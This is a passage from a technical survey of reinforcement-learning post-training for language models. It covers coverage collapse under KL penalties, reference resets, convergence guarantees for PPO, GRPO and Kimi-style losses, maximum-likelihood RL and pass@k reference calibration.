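If ε and the learning rate are very small, the equations imply that the best response is always less than two thirds as likely as the bad ones combined. When the combined probability of the bad responses has fallen from 50% to 1%, the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, and the probability of the best response has fallen from 17% to 0.7%.

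The KL penalty favours the best response as it becomes rarer, but β can be at most about 2.2ε, because otherwise even the optimal penalised policy would fall short by more than ε. With such a weak penalty, the pull towards the base model becomes noticeable only after the best response has almost disappeared.

Suppose the policy is within ε of the highest possible reward from step T onwards. The theorem states that at some earlier step the probability of the best response was below 7 · exp(−1/(4√ε)), and that

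T ≥ exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

for any penalty weight and any learning rate α up to 1/5. At ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the probability falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Without a penalty, the lower bound rises to about 10²⁷⁰ steps.

However, a policy stuck on the runner-up in this example loses almost nothing on average, because the runner-up has a reward of 0.9997 at ε = 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, the theorem is too weak to show any loss of coverage. Huang and colleagues also calculated a case with a larger gap, in which the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and the best response starts with probability 1/16. REINFORCE then needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, so the collapse delayed learning but did not stop it. With sampled gradients the delay could be much longer, because a response that never appears in a batch does not contribute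 to the gradient.

### Resetting the reference

A strong penalty would prevent the collapse, but with a fixed reference it would also keep the policy close to the base model. Huang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by regularly replacing the reference with the latest policy. Their method, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), repeats two steps:

1. Make the current policy the reference.
2. Train the policy until it nearly maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from this reference.

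As with ProRL's resets, the effects of successive rounds add up. After k rounds that each reach their exact optimum, the policy is

π_k(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x)

where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A single round with a penalty k times weaker has the same optimum. The table shows what this means at β = 0.5 for a response that has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the base model, if all other responses have a reward of 0.

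| Rounds | Probability of the good response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 8 | 90% |

The response's probability passes one half after seven rounds, counting the first, which uses the base model as the reference. If it started at one in a trillion, it would take 14 rounds. A response that starts at zero probability stays there however many rounds are run. Resetting the reference also doesn't remove the need for many samples, because an algorithm that learns each response's reward separately still has to find the rare response first.

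Resetting the reference improves on a single weak penalty because of the path that training takes. Along the exact path, the total probability of the optimal responses never falls, and after k rounds the average reward is within β · log(C_base)/k of the maximum. In the calculation with a runner-up at 0.8, resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced the time to reach 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

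Huang and colleagues prove that the method tolerates small errors. If each of T rounds ends close enough to its exact optimum, the final shortfall is at most β · log(2C_base)/T, and on most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the base model to write an optimal response. But the errors must be extremely small. With C_base = 6 and 100 rounds, the KL divergence from each optimum must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the guarantee on the policy's likelihood then holds for at least 79% of prompts. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

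Resets are riskier when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of that model. Seven rounds at β = 0.5 multiply the odds of a good response by 1.2 million, but they do the same for a bad response that the reward model overrates. DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on a mathematics model, resets the reference when it retrains the reward model. This timing is sensible if the new training data include the latest policy's responses.

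### Guarantees for variants of PPO, GRPO and the Kimi methods

Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of gradient steps and samples it needs grows only polynomially with C_base and 1/ε. They prove that several versions of existing methods with resets have this property. Most of the proofs assume that training adjusts only the weights on d fixed features and that the reward is linear in the same features.

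PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. To correct for the change in the policy since it wrote the batch, it weights each response by the density ratio between the current policy and the one that wrote it. With resets and β = B, where B limits the size of the rewards, this needs on the order of

C_base · B³ / ε³

gradient steps and about d times as many samples, up to logarithmic factors. The strong penalty keeps the density ratios within a round below a constant, so the gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still far from the round's optimum.

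PPO normally also clips the density ratios, ignoring any gain from pushing them beyond set limits. Huang and colleagues find that clipping and the penalty have different benefits. Clipping limits how much a few very large ratios can distort an estimate from a finite batch, including for other kinds of model. It does not make the optimisation easier, and for the clipped version they assume that the developer can solve each round's problem. The analysis uses raw rewards, so it applies only to a simplified form of GRPO without the comparison within groups.

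The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used a squared loss instead. It fits β log(π/π_t) to the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Because π_t is the latest policy, the resets are built in. Reaching the exact optimum would require subtracting β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), which is larger than the average reward. Subtracting the average reward biases the result towards the current policy. A stronger penalty controls this bias, but the number of steps then grows as 1/ε^3.5 instead of 1/ε³. Estimating the correct quantity from about 1/ε extra responses per prompt brings the number of steps back to 1/ε³ but raises the number of samples to 1/ε⁴.

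Another version avoids the problem by drawing two responses from the latest policy and fitting the difference between their rewards, which cancels the unknown quantity. It needs on the order of C_base · B³/ε³ steps and as many samples. Online DPO also uses pairs but keeps the base model as the reference. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes it vulnerable to coverage collapse, although their proof covers only REINFORCE.

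These guarantees show that exponential slowdowns are avoidable, but the bounds are large. In the example with the runner-up at 1 − 3ε, the bound for PPO without clipping falls below the minimum for REINFORCE only when ε is less than about 0.00006, ignoring constants and logarithms. All the bounds also grow at least in proportion to C_base, so preserving the base model's coverage does not make up for poor initial coverage.

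### Giving more weight to hard prompts

An algorithm can also lose breadth by concentrating on prompts that the model already answers fairly well. When answers are either right or wrong, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the probability of success on a prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) maximises the average of log p instead, so raising p from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

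This objective is closely related to pass@k, because

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over only the correct responses includes more terms. With N responses per prompt, this gives the first N terms on average, so drawing more responses changes the objective as well as reducing noise. In practice, they subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

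The table shows the resulting advantage of a correct response in a group of 16.

| Correct responses in the group | No division | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Tajwar and colleagues trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems. In seven of eight comparisons across four benchmarks, the trained models had higher pass@k at large k than both the base model and the GRPO version. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answers, they also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models. A 360-million-parameter model trained the same way for up to 50 passes over GSM8K learned more slowly at first than one trained with GRPO, but it overtook the GRPO model after about 30 passes and lost much less pass@k.

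The results suggest that some of the lost coverage in earlier experiments came from the choice of objective. But the method still learns nothing from a group with no correct response. It also doesn't preserve variety among the solutions to one problem, since for a single prompt the gradients of p and log p point in the same direction. Tajwar and colleagues developed it for rewards of 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply directly to preference scores.

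### Reference calibration

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, keep the KL penalty and a fixed reference, but replace the expected reward with pass@k. They prove that the optimal policy is the same as for the ordinary objective with a different penalty weight on each prompt:

β_eff(x) = β / [k · (1 − p*(x))^(k−1)]

Here p*(x) is the optimal policy's success probability, which one can calculate from the reference model's. The table gives the results at β = 0.5.

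| Success under the reference model | Optimum for pass@1 | Optimum for pass@4 | β_eff for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 128 |
| 50% | 88% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 7% | 24% | 0.29 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.28% | 0.13 |

The pass@4 objective keeps the policy almost unchanged on easy prompts and allows much larger changes on hard ones. On a prompt that the reference model almost never solves, β_eff is close to β/k, which allows about as much change as k resets.

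With the formula, the developer doesn't need to draw k new responses per prompt during training. Before training, the developer samples a fixed set of responses from the reference model, uses them to estimate the model's success probability on each prompt, and calculates β_eff. Matrenok and colleagues call this reference calibration. In their tests, calibration added at most 5% to the training time, and the samples can be reused in later runs. An ordinary algorithm can then train with one new response per prompt, and it performed about as well in their tests as a dedicated pass@k method that drew k responses per prompt.

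In one set of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were trained on MATH and tested on the 2026 AIME. Training for pass@1 gave its largest gains when the models had few attempts. Training for pass@2 or pass@4 usually gained less with few attempts but did better with many. This is evidence that a developer can choose how much to sharpen a model. However, it concerns only the optimum, and because the reference is fixed, it doesn't show whether training can lose coverage before reaching that optimum.

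For rewards on a continuous scale, the penalty weight would have to vary between responses as well as prompts. Matrenok and colleagues therefore also derive a formula for win-rate rewards, which replace a response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that it equals or beats. They apply the formula to code, scoring each program by the share of tests it passes, and find the same trade-off between few and many attempts. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score, but programs scored this way often do.

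Win-rate rewards limit how much a response's probability can rise much more than ordinary rewards on the same scale. By the formula, no density ratio can exceed 1 + 1/β, whatever the value of k. At β = 0.1 the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for ordinary rewards, so a response with a probability of one in a million could rise to at most 11 in a million. A rare, outstanding response gains little because its win rate is barely higher than that of a response in the top 1%. Increasing k preserves breadth mainly at the bottom of the ranking. The optimal policy for k = 1 makes the lowest-ranked responses about 2,200 times less likely than the reference model does, while the optimal policy for k = 4 only halves their probability.
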